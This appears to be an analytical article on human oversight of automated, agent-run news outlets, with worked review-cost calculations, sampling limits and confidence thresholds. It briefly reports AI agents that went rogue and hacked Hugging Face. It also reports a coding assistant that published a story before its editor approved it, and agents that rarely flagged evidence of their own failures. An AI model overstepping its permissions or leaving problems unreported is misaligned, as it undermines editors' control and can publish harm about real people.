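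These rules are harder to apply in borderline cases. If a mayor resigns after prosecutors charge her, the story is about both politics and a court case, and someone has to decide in advance which rule applies. Readers may be able to identify an unnamed child by combining the village, the school and a parent's job, even though each detail is harmless alone. Banning court stories protects people, but a reader who relied only on Redazione Zero would learn nothing about the courts. That is tolerable while other outlets report on them.

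Source requirements are a less strict kind of rule. RuntimeWire, an American technology site that the entrepreneur Ryan Merket founded in May 2026, holds a story if the evidence is thin or if the system cannot verify an account or attribute a central fact. Such rules could become stricter with the "News Atom", which, according to the Reuters Institute, Raghu has been introducing at Scroll. It labels each sentence of journalism with its origin and attribution, so software could refuse any sentence that has no label. But a claim that has a source can still be wrong, as the USGS alert about the 1925 earthquake was.

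### What a score can filter

Other outlets let the system write freely and publish only the drafts that score well. Moj Kraj, in Croatia, follows more than 2,000 sources to cover over 124 localities. Its developer, Tihomir Jauk, has the system score each draft on neutrality and other factors, according to *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). (AI drafted that article, and Abu-Fadel edited it.) Of Moj Kraj's roughly 100 drafts a day, 20 to 30 score high enough to be published.

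RuntimeWire is far more selective. It published 2.3% of the 71,796 stories written over one period, or about 1,650, according to the site's own statistics, cited in Ingram's *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI*.

Readers can infer little about accuracy from the high rejection rate unless they know what the score measures. The rejected drafts may have been dull, or near-copies of one another. Selecting for news value could even raise the share of false stories. Suppose 1% of drafts are false, and false drafts are three times as likely as true ones to clear the threshold because they are more surprising. Then about 3% of the published stories are false. Quakebot had the same problem, because a report of a large earthquake is highly newsworthy even if the earthquake did not happen.

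A neutrality score may also favour a bland summary of a council's press release over an accurate account of a row about it, and nobody would notice, because the accurate account would never be published. Thresholds also affect which places get news. If Moj Kraj publishes at most 30 stories a day for 124 places, and each story concerns one place, at least 94 places have no story on a given day. An editor could test whether the score measures accuracy by checking for errors in 50 drafts from just above the threshold and 50 from just below it. If the two groups contain equally many errors, the score does not measure accuracy, and raising the threshold will only reduce the number of stories published.

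### Verifiers that share the writer's mistakes

Redazione Zero's verifiers are better than a score alone because they check for particular errors and can block the story. They help less if they miss the same errors as the writer.

Suppose a writing agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 drafts and a verifier catches 80% of them, leaving ten. The outlet adds a second verifier that also catches 80% when tested alone. If the two fail independently, the second catches eight of the remaining ten errors, and two get through. But if all ten come from a false report on a site that every model treats as reliable, the second verifier will find the same 40 errors as the first, and ten will still get through. Each verifier scores 80% in both cases, so the publisher can't tell which case applies by testing them one at a time.

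Using models from two companies, as Redazione Zero does to gather news, should reduce this overlap. It probably works best against errors specific to one model, such as confusing two politicians with similar names. It helps much less when the articles the models find are wrong. Two agents that search separately and find the same false story seem to confirm each other, although both may depend on one careless reporter. A human fact-checker can be fooled in the same way, but she can also call a witness.

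It is not known how often Redazione Zero's verifiers miss the writer's errors. One of the site's four published corrections involved a misinterpreted fact-check, so even material meant to catch errors can introduce one. Salmeri could measure how often the verifiers miss errors with fairly little effort by planting several kinds in test drafts, including some based on a false source, and recording which ones get past every verifier. This would be much more useful than a general accuracy score for each model.

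### Watching the system at work

Live supervision is supposed to catch what the rules did not foresee. How much of it is possible depends first on how quickly a story must be published. Bloomberg and Reuters sell terminals on which software reads a company's earnings release and almost instantly publishes a headline, such as whether the company beat expectations. Diakopoulos notes that putting a person in the loop would slow the headlines down and make them less valuable to traders, who accept some risk of error in exchange for speed. AP's earnings stories, by contrast, went out five minutes to an hour after the release. On that schedule, there is time to hold a story for review, and hardly any ordinary reader would notice the delay.

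RuntimeWire's best-known story shows how fast a system with some human control can be. In August 2026, OpenAI employees told the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas new details of how more than 1,200 of the company's AI agents had gone rogue and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Merket, who was not there, noticed the disclosure in a live transcript, judged that it was news and gave it to his agents, which compared it with official material and records of the incident. By his account to Kahn, the first version was online about six minutes later. Wired published a reporter's story more than three hours after that. *When an AI news site breaks a story* (Roush, 2026) quotes Merket telling Wired that he had been rushing because he knew reporters in the audience were after the same scoop.

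The episode is weaker evidence for autonomous news than it seems, because Merket made the most important editorial decision, that this was a story. Without that decision, nothing would have appeared. He was in the loop at the start for that item, though the agents did the reporting and writing. The episode is also a single case that became famous because it succeeded. Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?* called the article's tone flat and mechanical, though readers can probably accept that in a six-minute scoop.

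A system that publishes 1,000 items in a 16-hour day puts out about one a minute. If checking an item takes three minutes, a supervisor who does nothing else can check only a third of them. Live supervision at scale therefore means responding to alarms, and when errors are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 items are faulty and the alarm catches eight of them, but it also goes off for 5% of the sound items. The supervisor gets about 58 alarms a day, 50 of them false, and will soon expect each new one to be false too.

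Reporters can tolerate false alarms about data errors more easily when those alarms lead to stories. Unusual figures tend to be either mistakes or news, so reporters have a reason to check them. Klackspark, a Swedish site that covers every local football match in one province, published short automated match reports and alerted its 14 sports reporters when something unusual appeared in the data. One alert concerned a girl who had scored ten goals in a game. A reporter called her, and his article was among the most read on the site that week. The ten goals could also have been a typing error, which the same call would have revealed.

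The system's response to an unanswered alarm matters as much as how often alarms go off. Publishing by default is especially risky at small outlets, where the only supervisor may be asleep. *How I Built RuntimeWire* (Merket, 2026) describes a system that "wakes up before you do", chooses and writes the news, makes a narrated video, posts it to YouTube and X, adds a podcast episode and emails a recap to subscribers.

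A stop button for that system has to do more than take down a web page. The article can change in seconds, but nobody can unsend the email, and the video may already be on other people's accounts. It would make sense to publish the web page first and hold the email for an hour, so that an early complaint can still stop the version that is hardest to correct. The button should also work at several levels. If a data feed reports earthquakes that never happened, the supervisor needs to be able to stop everything that depends on the feed, rather than delete a single report or shut down the whole site. Corrections are harder still for AP, because local papers reprint its stories and each paper has to act on the correction.

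### Complaints and corrections

At Redazione Zero, people exercise judgment mostly after publication. Readers can challenge an article and get a reply within 48 hours, and Salmeri himself decides whether to correct or withdraw it. Abu-Fadel quotes him as saying, "The system writes, but it does not rule on its own conduct." This division is sound because a model that misread a document may well misread it again when a reader objects, and readers should not have to argue with the machine they are complaining about.

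Still, 48 hours is a long time in daily news, because most of a story's readers will have read it by then. The system also works only if someone notices the error and writes in.

Readers are good at noticing errors about places they know. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The newspaper without journalists* describes We-News, an Italian site with AI-generated articles and columnists, which illustrated a story about Corsico with a seaside view in the style of the Cinque Terre. Any resident could have pointed out that Corsico, on the edge of Milan, is not by the sea, though in this case the complaints came from the national order of journalists and their union, which want the whole site shut. Invented events in distant places are much harder to spot. The newsletter *A right-wing media chain tried to replace 47 newspapers with AI* relied on a story from what seems to be an entirely AI-generated newsroom. The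 story did not appear to be real, and some of the papers it listed as closed seemed to be still publishing. The newsletter's writer follows the subject closely but found out only because someone else got in touch.

For the same reasons, a count of corrections is not an error rate. Redazione Zero's four corrections might mean that the site is very accurate or that few readers check it. The three corrections that Merket reported for RuntimeWire in a 2026 interview are ambiguous in the same way. The number of corrections is roughly the number of errors multiplied by the share that someone reports and the share of those that the publisher accepts, so an outlet that makes complaining easy will look worse by this measure than an equally accurate one that hides its email address.

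Daily News, an American company, relies on software even for the review. Paul Allen, a co-founder of the genealogy site Ancestry.com, launched it in October 2026. Anyone the company selects can run a paper for a town and fill it with AI-generated articles. The articles draw on Allen's earlier site, Citizen Portal, which collects government documents and transcripts of municipal meetings. Columbia Journalism Review's *Automating Local News* counted 45 publications in early December. Of these, 34 had a human editor, who could make as many or as few decisions as they liked. The other 11 carried the label "Automated edition: this paper has no local editor yet."

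After publication, the company's AI scores each article for newsworthiness, sources cited and political leaning. None of these scores measures accuracy, though the one for sources comes close. An article that attributes a councillor's words to a colleague could do well on all three. A bad score also changes nothing unless somebody reads it and takes down the article. If nobody at the company has that job for the 11 automated editions, they are close to having a human out of the loop, even if staff could intervene in principle. Readers can at least learn this from the label.

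An editor may make less difference than one would hope. Omar Billawala, a part-time contracts attorney, runs the San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland papers, and spends four to six hours a day working with the agents by text or voice. He told Columbia Journalism Review that it is hard to be objective "at a distance". Meeting transcripts can be a decent source for what people said in public, but someone who attended would know if the real argument took place in the corridor. Allen expects to cover thousands of communities within months, so it will soon matter a great deal how many of them have an editor and how much those editors read.

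No one has published an independent audit of the accuracy of any of these outlets. Abu-Fadel points out that the Reuters Institute feature does not include one, and that it describes small operations whose methods might not suit a large newsroom. Small operations are easy to audit, though. Moj Kraj publishes about 300 stories in 10 to 15 days, and a few people who know the region could check them all in a month.

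### How much a clean sample proves

An outlet that publishes 1,000 items a day can't check them all, so it has to take a sample. Suppose an editor picks 300 items at random, checks them thoroughly and finds no errors. It is tempting to conclude that the system makes none. But if a share *p* of all items is faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* items contains no faulty one is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

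With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, the chance of a clean sample is about 5%, so the editor can't comfortably rule out an error rate of 1%. In general, after *n* clean items the true rate may still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

The editor probably also misses some faulty items. If she catches only half of those she reads, a clean sample of 300 provides about as much evidence as a clean sample of 150 would if she caught them all, so all the limits double.

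| Clean items in a random sample | Error rate that is still possible | Faulty items at 1,000 a day | The same, if the checker catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 a day | 200 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day | 20 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day | 2 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 10 days | 1 every 5 days |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. The rule also assumes that the sample is random. An editor who checks only the most-read stories, or only those published before lunch, learns about only those stories. Changes to the system can also make the result out of date. A clean sample from October is weak evidence about a system that got a new model in November, but a cosmetic change, such as a new font, doesn't require starting over.

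Samples are good at finding common faults but usually miss rare ones. If a broken template spoils 250 of the day's 1,000 items, a random sample of ten has a 94% chance of including at least one of them, so the editor will probably find out that day. But if one item a day accuses the wrong person of a crime, a daily sample of ten will include such an item on only one day in 100. On average, about 100 people will have had a false story published about them by the time the editor sees one, though some of them will presumably have complained sooner if they knew about the story.

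### Patterns that no single item shows

Editors cannot spot other faults by reading a single item, however carefully they read it. The BBC gives the example of a translation tool that favours male pronouns. Finnish, for instance, has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a tool that translates a Finnish sentence about a doctor into English often has to guess. "He" is a reasonable guess in any single story, but across many stories the tool guesses "he" too often.

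The weaker the tendency, the more texts it takes to detect. Suppose the guesses should split evenly and the tool chooses "he" 55% of the time. In 100 guesses, chance alone typically moves the result by about five percentage points, so a fair tool could easily produce 55. In 10,000 guesses, chance typically moves it by about half a point, so a five-point gap is ten times what chance would explain. An editor who approves 40 drafts a shift might work with the tool for months without noticing, particularly since she would have to keep count, which a program can do in a few seconds.

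Kasper Lindskow, who heads AI at the Danish publisher JP/Politikens, told the Reuters Institute that having a human check one generated text is different from having a human look across the output, "where you can see patterns". He thinks the second kind of check is always worth adding and will become necessary as newsrooms use more generative AI. It matters even as individual items improve, because a larger share of the remaining problems is likely to be in patterns across stories, such as which towns get coverage, whom the stories quote, or how often they lead with a company's own account of itself.

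An editor still has to judge what split of pronouns would be right. An even split is wrong for a story about a men's football team, and if 80% of a country's chief executives are men, a tool that makes half of them women is inaccurate. The editor should write down the expected split before seeing the results, because almost any split can be made to look reasonable afterwards. Comparing the tool's output with the newsroom's own human translations is a practical start, though it won't reveal any bias that the translators and the tool share.

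Pattern audits also reduce the people affected by errors to a count. Auditors might find that a system misstates people's ages 0.2% of the time and rightly conclude that human reporters do so more often. That average is no comfort to a woman whom a report about her marriage describes as 15 when she is 51. At 1,000 items a day, the system could misstate two people's ages every day, and a monthly chart would not identify them. Preventing such an error requires a rule that anticipates it or a person who reads the story before publication.

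## Deciding which items need a person

Few newsrooms can afford to have an editor read everything, and few would want to publish everything unread, so they have to sort. The PDPC suggests a matrix for this, with the probability of harm on one axis and its severity on the other. A newsroom might fill in the four boxes like this:

| Harm from an error | Errors are rare | Errors are common |
|---|---|---|
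| Serious | A court report based on the written judgment | An accusation that an AI agent pieced together from social media |
| Minor | Tomorrow's weather, from the national forecaster | Automatic captions on a council's live stream |

The accusation plainly needs a person, if a newsroom should automate such stories at all, and the weather report probably doesn't. The court report and the captions are harder to decide, and the PDPC does not prescribe a level of control for them. Its one worked example is an online shop that recommends food without human involvement. The recommendations may often be poor, but the customer still decides what to buy. The same reasoning would apply to a recipe newsletter but not to a court report, because the person named in the report has no say in whether to accept it.

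The PDPC also mentions whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether anyone can reverse it and obtain recourse, and whether a person can feasibly take part. Harm from news is mostly intangible, which makes it easy to underestimate. Recourse is uneven, since a large company's press office will call within minutes, while a teenager in a police item may not know she can complain.

Feasibility is the factor most open to abuse. The PDPC cites the ride-hailing company Grab, which makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute and leaves them to software. Nobody could review that many, but Grab also considered that a poor allocation does little or no harm to life. Volume alone would not have justified leaving them to software. A newsroom that produces more court reports than it can check can produce fewer, or none, as Redazione Zero does.

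### A rule for review

The matrix gives no answer when harm is serious but rare, so it helps to put numbers on the axes. Let *p* be the chance that an item contains a serious error, *L* the harm that the error would do, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *c* the cost of the review, including any delay. If nobody reads the item, the expected harm is *pL*. If someone does, the expected harm falls to *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, but the newsroom pays *c*. Review is therefore worth it when

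*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

Two examples with invented figures show how to weigh the cost of review against the harm it prevents. A weather item has a 0.5% chance of a serious error that would do $50 of harm, and an editor would catch the error 80% of the time. Review therefore prevents 0.5% × $50 × 0.8 = $0.20 of expected harm. If review takes three minutes and costs $2, it costs more than the harm it prevents, and the newsroom should automate the item. A court report has a 2% chance of an error that would do $20,000 of harm. With the same catch rate, review prevents 2% × $20,000 × 0.8 = $320 of expected harm, so an editor should read the report even if that takes an hour and costs $40.

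The court report clearly needs an editor. Even if the editor caught only 30% of the errors, review would prevent $120 of expected harm. The weather item would need an editor only if an error did more than $500 of harm, which is unlikely for a wrong afternoon temperature but quite possible for a flood warning.

Other items are much closer to the line, and there the estimate of *p* matters. Poynter, a journalism institute, reported on automated sports stories at Richland Source, a local site. Readers' complaints suggested the stories were about 99.9% accurate, but the site's Jay Allred thought the real figure was "probably more like 99.6%". His estimate raises *p* from 0.1% to 0.4%. If an error would do $1,000 of harm and the catch rate is still 80%, review would prevent $0.80 of expected harm on the first estimate and $3.20 on the second. At $2 a check, review would be worth paying for only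 on Allred's estimate.

The rule also assumes that reviewers introduce no errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) makes a similar calculation for software that reads financial documents, but includes reviewers' own errors in the loss that remains after review. It recommends measuring how often reviewers "correct" something that was right. In news, these mistakes could outweigh the benefit of reviewing very accurate systems. If 0.5% of drafts are wrong and an editor fixes 80% of those, she removes errors from 0.4% of drafts. If she also spoils one good draft in 200, she adds errors to about 0.5%, leaving slightly more drafts with errors than if she had not reviewed them.

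The cost of a check, *c*, depends on what the editor would otherwise have done, not just on their wage. ARLnow, a local news site in Virginia, began sending an automated morning newsletter because, as Nieman Lab reported, having a reporter write it would have cut into reporting. In a newsroom of three people, checking may displace the only original story of the day.

When checking time is fixed, the newsroom should rank items by how much harm a minute of review prevents. An editor with one hour left could spend it on the court report and prevent $320 of expected harm, or on twelve five-minute checks that each prevent $40, or $480 in total. She should do the short checks and hold the court report until tomorrow rather than publish it unread because the hour is over. The Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2025* also describes Scroll's limit on AI-assisted copy, which avoids that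 mistake.

### Sorting by topic

Nobody does these calculations for each story. People usually sort items by topic or type instead. Nicholas De Leon, a senior reporter at Consumer Reports, built the local Arizona site Tucson Daily Brief in his spare time. The site automatically publishes summaries of other outlets' feeds of new stories, while a person reviews higher-stakes coverage, as Abu-Fadel reports. By contrast, the editor-in-chief of Montreal's Journal Métro, its only human employee, verifies every AI draft, which avoids sorting mistakes but limits the paper to what one person can read.

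The Sam Ellis Show's *The Newsroom They're Trying to Build* (2026), a human-edited article by an AI journalist, describes De Leon's process in more detail. For town meetings, software transcribes the streamed audio and drafts a report. De Leon checks the draft against the transcript, edits it and approves it. He considers the drafts about 90% ready. But the transcription software can mangle Spanish-language names, and a draft that repeats a mangled name will still match the transcript. He can catch the error only if he knows the name or looks it up, so *d* is lower for names than for votes.

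Nobody reads the assembled morning brief before it goes out. De Leon's *October 31, 2026*, one of these briefs, opened with a flood watch and went on to name a driver whom a jury had convicted over a fatal crash. Both items carry far higher stakes than a routine summary. Skipping review seems reasonable when other newsrooms have already edited the stories, but if the software had attached the wrong name to the conviction, the harm would have been the same as in a full court report.

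Routine items can defame people just as badly as dramatic ones. A list of restaurant inspections might confuse two restaurants with similar names and report cockroaches at the wrong one. An item about property sales might say that a councillor bought land from a developer when her brother had bought it. Such items can seem harmless because editors file them under public records. It would be safer to sort items by content than by section, and to send an editor anything that links an identifiable person or business to wrongdoing, illness or money trouble.

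Software would have to do that sorting, and it will miss some cases. If an outlet publishes 1,000 items a day, 20 of them contain an accusation and the software recognises 95% of those, one accusation a day is still published without an editor reading it, and a small daily sample would rarely include it. The newsroom can set the software to send all uncertain cases to an editor. At three minutes each, 50 needless checks a day would take two and a half hours, which is a lot of staff time for a small site but not for a national one.

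A sorting rule also needs technical enforcement. De Leon told the show that a coding assistant published a story about possible school closures online before he approved it. One of the schools it named was no longer on the district's list. He withdrew the story, and the assistant now has to get his permission for every change that readers would see. The story was of a kind that he reviews, but the assistant was able to publish it without his approval.

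De Leon learned something similar at The Raytrace, his site about video games, where he let software decide whether to email companies for comment. It emailed a games company's merchandise help desk twice about one story and sent another request for a story he had already abandoned. The software now has to check that the address belongs to a press office and that no earlier request to the company is still open. When the model is uncertain, the email stays in the drafts folder. Holding uncertain items is a good default for articles too, because it risks a delay rather than a correction.

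### Sorting by the model's confidence

A rule based on topic treats two court reports the same even if their risks are very different. Alternatively, the system can give each draft a confidence score and send drafts that score below a threshold to an editor. If the score is the probability that the draft is right, the newsroom can use one minus the score as *p* in the rule.

Using a model's confidence to choose which stories to review works only if that confidence matches its real accuracy. Suppose a model rates a story 99% likely to be correct, an error would do $300 of harm, an editor would catch it 80% of the time and a check costs $5. Review seems to prevent only 1% × $300 × 0.8 = $2.40 of expected harm, so the story is published without a check. But if only 90% of the stories with that rating are correct, review would have prevented $24 of expected harm, which is more than the check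 costs.

A newsroom can correct for overconfident scores by checking a few hundred drafts to see how often those marked 99% are right. If 90% of them are, it can read "99%" as "90%" from then on. It can't do much with scores that fail to separate good drafts from bad ones. A model that is right 95% of the time and marks every draft as 95% certain is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help an editor choose which drafts to read.

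The best-known figures on this come from medicine. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026), a paper from the AI data company Scale AI, tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. One task was to decide whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a percentage for its confidence. The paper used half the cases to choose a threshold for each system, and the other half to test whether the system and its reviewers together would reliably get at least 76% of the cases right.

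GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of the first half and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of the test cases to a reviewer to meet the target, while Sonnet 5 had to send only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. The published figures imply that about 84% of the answers it released without review were right, against 78% for GPT-5.4. A newsroom choosing by accuracy alone would have seen almost no difference between the two models and might have picked GPT-5.4, which needed about a third more checking.

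However, no reviewers took part, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a person would resolve 90% of the cases sent to them. With a weaker reviewer, both systems might have needed more review or failed the test. Both also beat the target by several points because the thresholds included a safety margin, so they could have met it with less review. The pattern was reversed for Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3. They were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was more informative, but Qwen needed review for 61.9% of cases and MiniMax for 33.9%. Qwen's scores did not allow a threshold close to the target, and the nearest usable one sent far too many cases to review.

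Even Sonnet 5's confidence scores were only moderately useful. Given a right answer and a wrong one, they would identify the right one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The Gemini models stated 100% confidence in up to 73% of cases, and one of them could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. A 76% target would also be far too low for news, since nearly a quarter of the stories could be wrong. These percentages don't transfer to newsrooms, but newsrooms can use the same method of testing the model and its reviewers together, on cases that nobody used to set the threshold.

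One threshold is unlikely to suit everything a newsroom publishes. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) used a model to extract facts from police accounts of road crashes, and examined what share of the records flagged by the model a person would have to review for 90% of the flags to be right. Six of the 16 facts needed no review, but for whether a vehicle had been going the wrong way, a person would have to review 72.2% of the flagged records. The share also depended heavily on the data used to check the model. Nearly every fact seemed to need almost complete review when the model was checked against the incomplete codes in the official records. Checking it against human readings of the accounts reduced the review needed for every fact that allowed both comparisons. A newsroom that tests its tool against an incomplete database could similarly end up reviewing far more than it needs to.

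Testing each type of story separately takes a lot of checking, but a newsroom doesn't have to find the best threshold for each. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) shows mathematically that experts need only evaluate enough outputs to approve a threshold that meets the quality standard and automates as much as the organisation wants. An editor who is happy to automate half of the match reports can stop checking once a threshold for that share meets the standard, without finding out whether automating 60% would also have been safe.

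Confidence also can't reflect information the system has missed. When a Croatian film educator died, Moj Kraj's software found a source that gave the day as Friday but missed another that gave it as Saturday. The publisher corrected the obituary after the Croatian Film Association contacted it. Nothing in the first source alone would have lowered a model's confidence. A rule that holds any story whose sources disagree would have been more useful here than a lower threshold, provided the system found both sources.

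*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much AI agents overlook. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in only 31% of the 95 runs, so an editor who relied on the agents' own warnings would have missed more than two-thirds of the failures. News systems may do better, since the tasks were mostly web research and other general work, and some of the agents were fairly old. Wang and colleagues think an independent judge that read the unused evidence could catch many of these failures. Such a judge would probably be a better basis for deciding which items need a person than the writer's own confidence.

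### The price of harm

*L* is the hardest number in the rule to set. The PDPC leaves each sector to define harm, and the news industry has no agreed way to measure the harm of a ruined reputation or a missed evacuation. An editor who wants to publish an item without reading it can therefore choose a low value for *L*.

It is often easier to start by calculating the break-even value of *L*. Review is worthwhile whenever *L* is greater than *c*/(*p* × *d*). For the court report, with an hour's check at $40, that is $40/(2% × 0.8), or $2,500. The editor only has to agree that a false report of a conviction does more than $2,500 of harm, which hardly anyone would dispute. She doesn't have to decide whether the harm is $20,000 or $200,000. The method gives no clear answer near the break-even point, but a wrong decision there costs little on average.

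More seriously, averages treat very different harms as equal. One error that does $20,000 of harm to one person counts the same as 400 errors that each do $50 of harm to a different reader. Many people would rather prevent the first, because nobody should have to bear so much harm for the sake of cheaper news. Chatrath and colleagues allow for this by adding a separate limit on severe failures, which a system has to meet however good its average is. The equivalent for a newsroom is a short list of stories that always go to an editor, without any calculation.

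Publishers also bear only part of the harm they cause. Suppose the false court report does $20,000 of harm to the person it names, but she probably won't sue, so the publisher expects to lose only $1,000. Review then saves the publisher 2% × $1,000 × 0.8 = $16, which is less than the $40 it costs. If the full $20,000 is counted, review prevents $320 of harm. A publisher that counts only its own losses could therefore follow the rule and still publish the report without review.

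A publisher's interests sometimes match those of the people it covers. Redazione Zero's ban on court reporting protects defendants as well as Salmeri, who told Kahn that the consequences of the system's decisions fall on him. But an editor may carefully check a story about a wealthy company that threatens to sue and not check one about a poor defendant, whom an error could hurt more. Editors should estimate *L* from the position of the person the error would hurt, before they know what the check will cost.

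### People as more than checkers

Under the rule, a person's only value is in removing errors. Agnes Stenbom Swedling, who founded a foresight lab at the Nordic media group Schibsted, thinks this role is too small. In her essay for the Reuters Institute, she argues that checking does not keep up as systems grow more complex, and that it cannot cover news that changes for each reader. It also makes poor use of journalists, whose judgment about what is meaningful or fair is harder to automate than producing text.

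She illustrates the alternative with two ways to organise coverage of company earnings. In the first, which she calls machine-centric, AI agents collect filings as they appear, write the articles and distribute them at once. Journalists are there mainly to take responsibility if something goes wrong. In the human-centric version, agents still write the basic reports, but they also point out unusual patterns, suggest connections with wider economic or political developments and prepare summaries for reporters. The reporters decide what is significant, interview people and investigate where it seems worthwhile.

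Suppose that 300 companies report in a week and one of them has twice as much unsold stock as a year earlier. In the machine-centric newsroom, an editor confirms that the figure matches the filing and approves the story. In the human-centric one, a reporter calls the company's suppliers and learns that a large customer has stopped ordering. The editor's check guards against an unlikely error, while the reporter's calls produce news that was not in any filing. To include this in the rule, a newsroom would add the expected value of the reporting to the harm that review prevents, which could justify spending an hour on an item with almost no risk of error.

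Stenbom Swedling's essay is an argument and reports no trial of either arrangement. It also does not say who would check the basic reports. As at Klackspark, a call about an unusual figure would expose a typing error, but nobody would notice a wrong figure that looked ordinary. The human-centric newsroom therefore still needs rules, sample checks and an editor for high-risk items. Her proposal is better understood as a plan for using the time that automation saves. Owners may have other plans for that time, such as employing fewer reporters, and she warns that most newsrooms are drifting towards the machine-centric version without intending to.

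De Leon's site has a small example of what she has in mind. Residents wanted to know whether Costco was coming to Oro Valley, a town north of Tucson. De Leon asked the town, which confirmed it was talking to Costco, and the developer, which was open to a large store. Costco declined to comment. AI helped him write the story, but he made the enquiries himself.

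## Combining audience data with editors' judgment in ranking the news

The Costco story answered a question that people in Oro Valley were already asking. A small-town reporter can learn of such questions by talking to residents, but a national news site has to infer what hundreds of thousands of readers want, mostly from what they click. News recommenders use those inferences to select and order stories. Editors have their own view of what readers should see first, so the software needs a rule for combining their judgment with the audience data.

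### From a pool of stories to an order

*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Aftenposten, a leading Norwegian newspaper, divides the ranking of its front page between editors and software. Editors place the first four articles by hand, along with three or four others further down. They also choose the pool of articles from which software fills the rest, which can be 90% of the page. The software scores each article in the pool from 0 to 100 and ranks the articles by score.

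Until late 2023 the score had three parts. Popularity, meaning recent clicks, counted for half. The share of people who clicked the article after seeing it on the front page counted for a quarter. The last quarter was a recency score, which combines the article's age with a news value that journalists assign when they publish it.

That winter the paper tested a fourth part, a prediction of how much each subscriber would want to read the article. The prediction came from collaborative filtering, which assumes that people who clicked on the same things in the past will do so again. The Fix's *How Norway's Aftenposten reinvented its homepage with AI-powered personalization* (2025) gives the example of readers who follow Taylor Swift and pop culture. They may get an article about the American footballer Travis Kelce even if they never read sport, because similar readers clicked on it. Aftenposten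 trained its model every three hours, and only on articles with at least 100 clicks, so the model had little basis for predicting interest in a story published ten minutes earlier.

The personal prediction counted for 20% of the new score, and the other parts shrank in proportion. An article that scored 72.5 under the old system would keep 80% of that, or 58 points. A subscriber's predicted interest of 90 would add 18 points, for a total of 76, while a predicted interest of 20 would add only 4, for a total of 62.

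In the new score, 80% of the weight is based on what readers have done or will probably do. The news value journalists assign counts only in the remaining 20%, the recency part, which also depends on the article's age. Aftenposten's editors therefore have most of their influence through the pool of articles and the few positions they fill by hand.

### What the weight decides

A simpler score, with only two inputs, makes the trade-off easier to see:

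score = *w* × predicted interest + (1 − *w*) × editorial value

Suppose a celebrity story has a predicted interest of 0.9 and an editorial value of 0.2, and a story about the council budget has 0.4 and 0.9. If *w* is 0.5, the budget story leads by 0.65 to 0.55. If *w* is 0.7, the celebrity story leads by 0.69 to 0.55. The two scores are equal when 0.2 + 0.7*w* = 0.9 − 0.5*w*, so the celebrity story leads whenever *w* is above about 0.58.

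A newsroom can test how many clicks it gains by raising the weight on audience data from 0.5 to 0.7, but whether those clicks justify moving a budget story down the page is an editorial decision, even if a data scientist enters the number. At Aftenposten, a deputy manager from the newsdesk set the weights together with a data analyst, a product manager and the team that runs the recommender. They gave personalization a small weight. Holzleitner and colleagues warn that a larger one could hide major news from people who don't normally read about the subject.

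The same *w* gives different readers different front pages. For a reader who follows local politics, predicted interest in the budget story might be 0.8 instead of 0.4. The celebrity story then leads only if *w* is above 0.875. If *w* is 0.7, she sees the budget story first, while most other readers see the celebrity story first.

Editors can also lose influence without anyone changing *w*. Suppose they are cautious and rate the celebrity story 0.5 and the budget 0.6. The celebrity story now leads whenever *w* is above 0.17. If editors rate everything near the middle of the scale, predicted interest almost entirely determines the order.

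### Where editors intervene

Editors at Sveriges Radio, Sweden's public radio broadcaster, rate every news clip in three ways before publication, according to *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society* (Zachrison, 2020), which Zachrison wrote as the broadcaster's head of digital news development. They mark the clip's size as "extraordinary", "large", "standard" or "light", and its life span as short, standard or long. They also judge how well it meets the broadcaster's own values, for example by reporting on location, covering a neglected area or including the people affected.

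The software turns these ratings into a score that starts to fall as soon as the clip is published. A major story might start with 25 points and go to the top. A couple of hours later, a fairly ordinary new story will overtake it. In September 2020, local newsrooms began to let the system order their websites and playlists, which editors had done by hand all day.

As Zachrison describes it, the score used no audience data, so *w* was zero. Software carried out a ranking driven by experts. But local desks rated most clips "standard", which Zachrison admits limited the mix. Without clicks to separate the clips, freshness presumably decided much of the order. Editors could still change a list they disliked, and Zachrison told Hamburg Media School's *Fünf Fragen an Olle Zachrison* that this was very easy to do.

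The New York Times uses both audience data and editors' judgment to rank stories on its home page, as Zhen Yang, a data scientist at the paper, explains in Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024). The paper publishes more than 250 stories a day, and its home page has room for 50 to 60. Algorithms help fill nearly half of the page, one block of stories at a time. Editors either pick the pool of stories for a block or write the rule that generates it. A "contextual bandit" usually ranks the pool. This program tries out stories on readers, more often shows those that get clicks, and adjusts for a reader's location or history.

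The Times combines audience data with a measure of editorial importance. Sometimes editors rank the stories in the pool; otherwise the software estimates a story's importance from how long it has held a prominent place on the home page. This saves editors work but repeats their earlier decisions, so a story they overlooked in the morning will count as unimportant in the afternoon.

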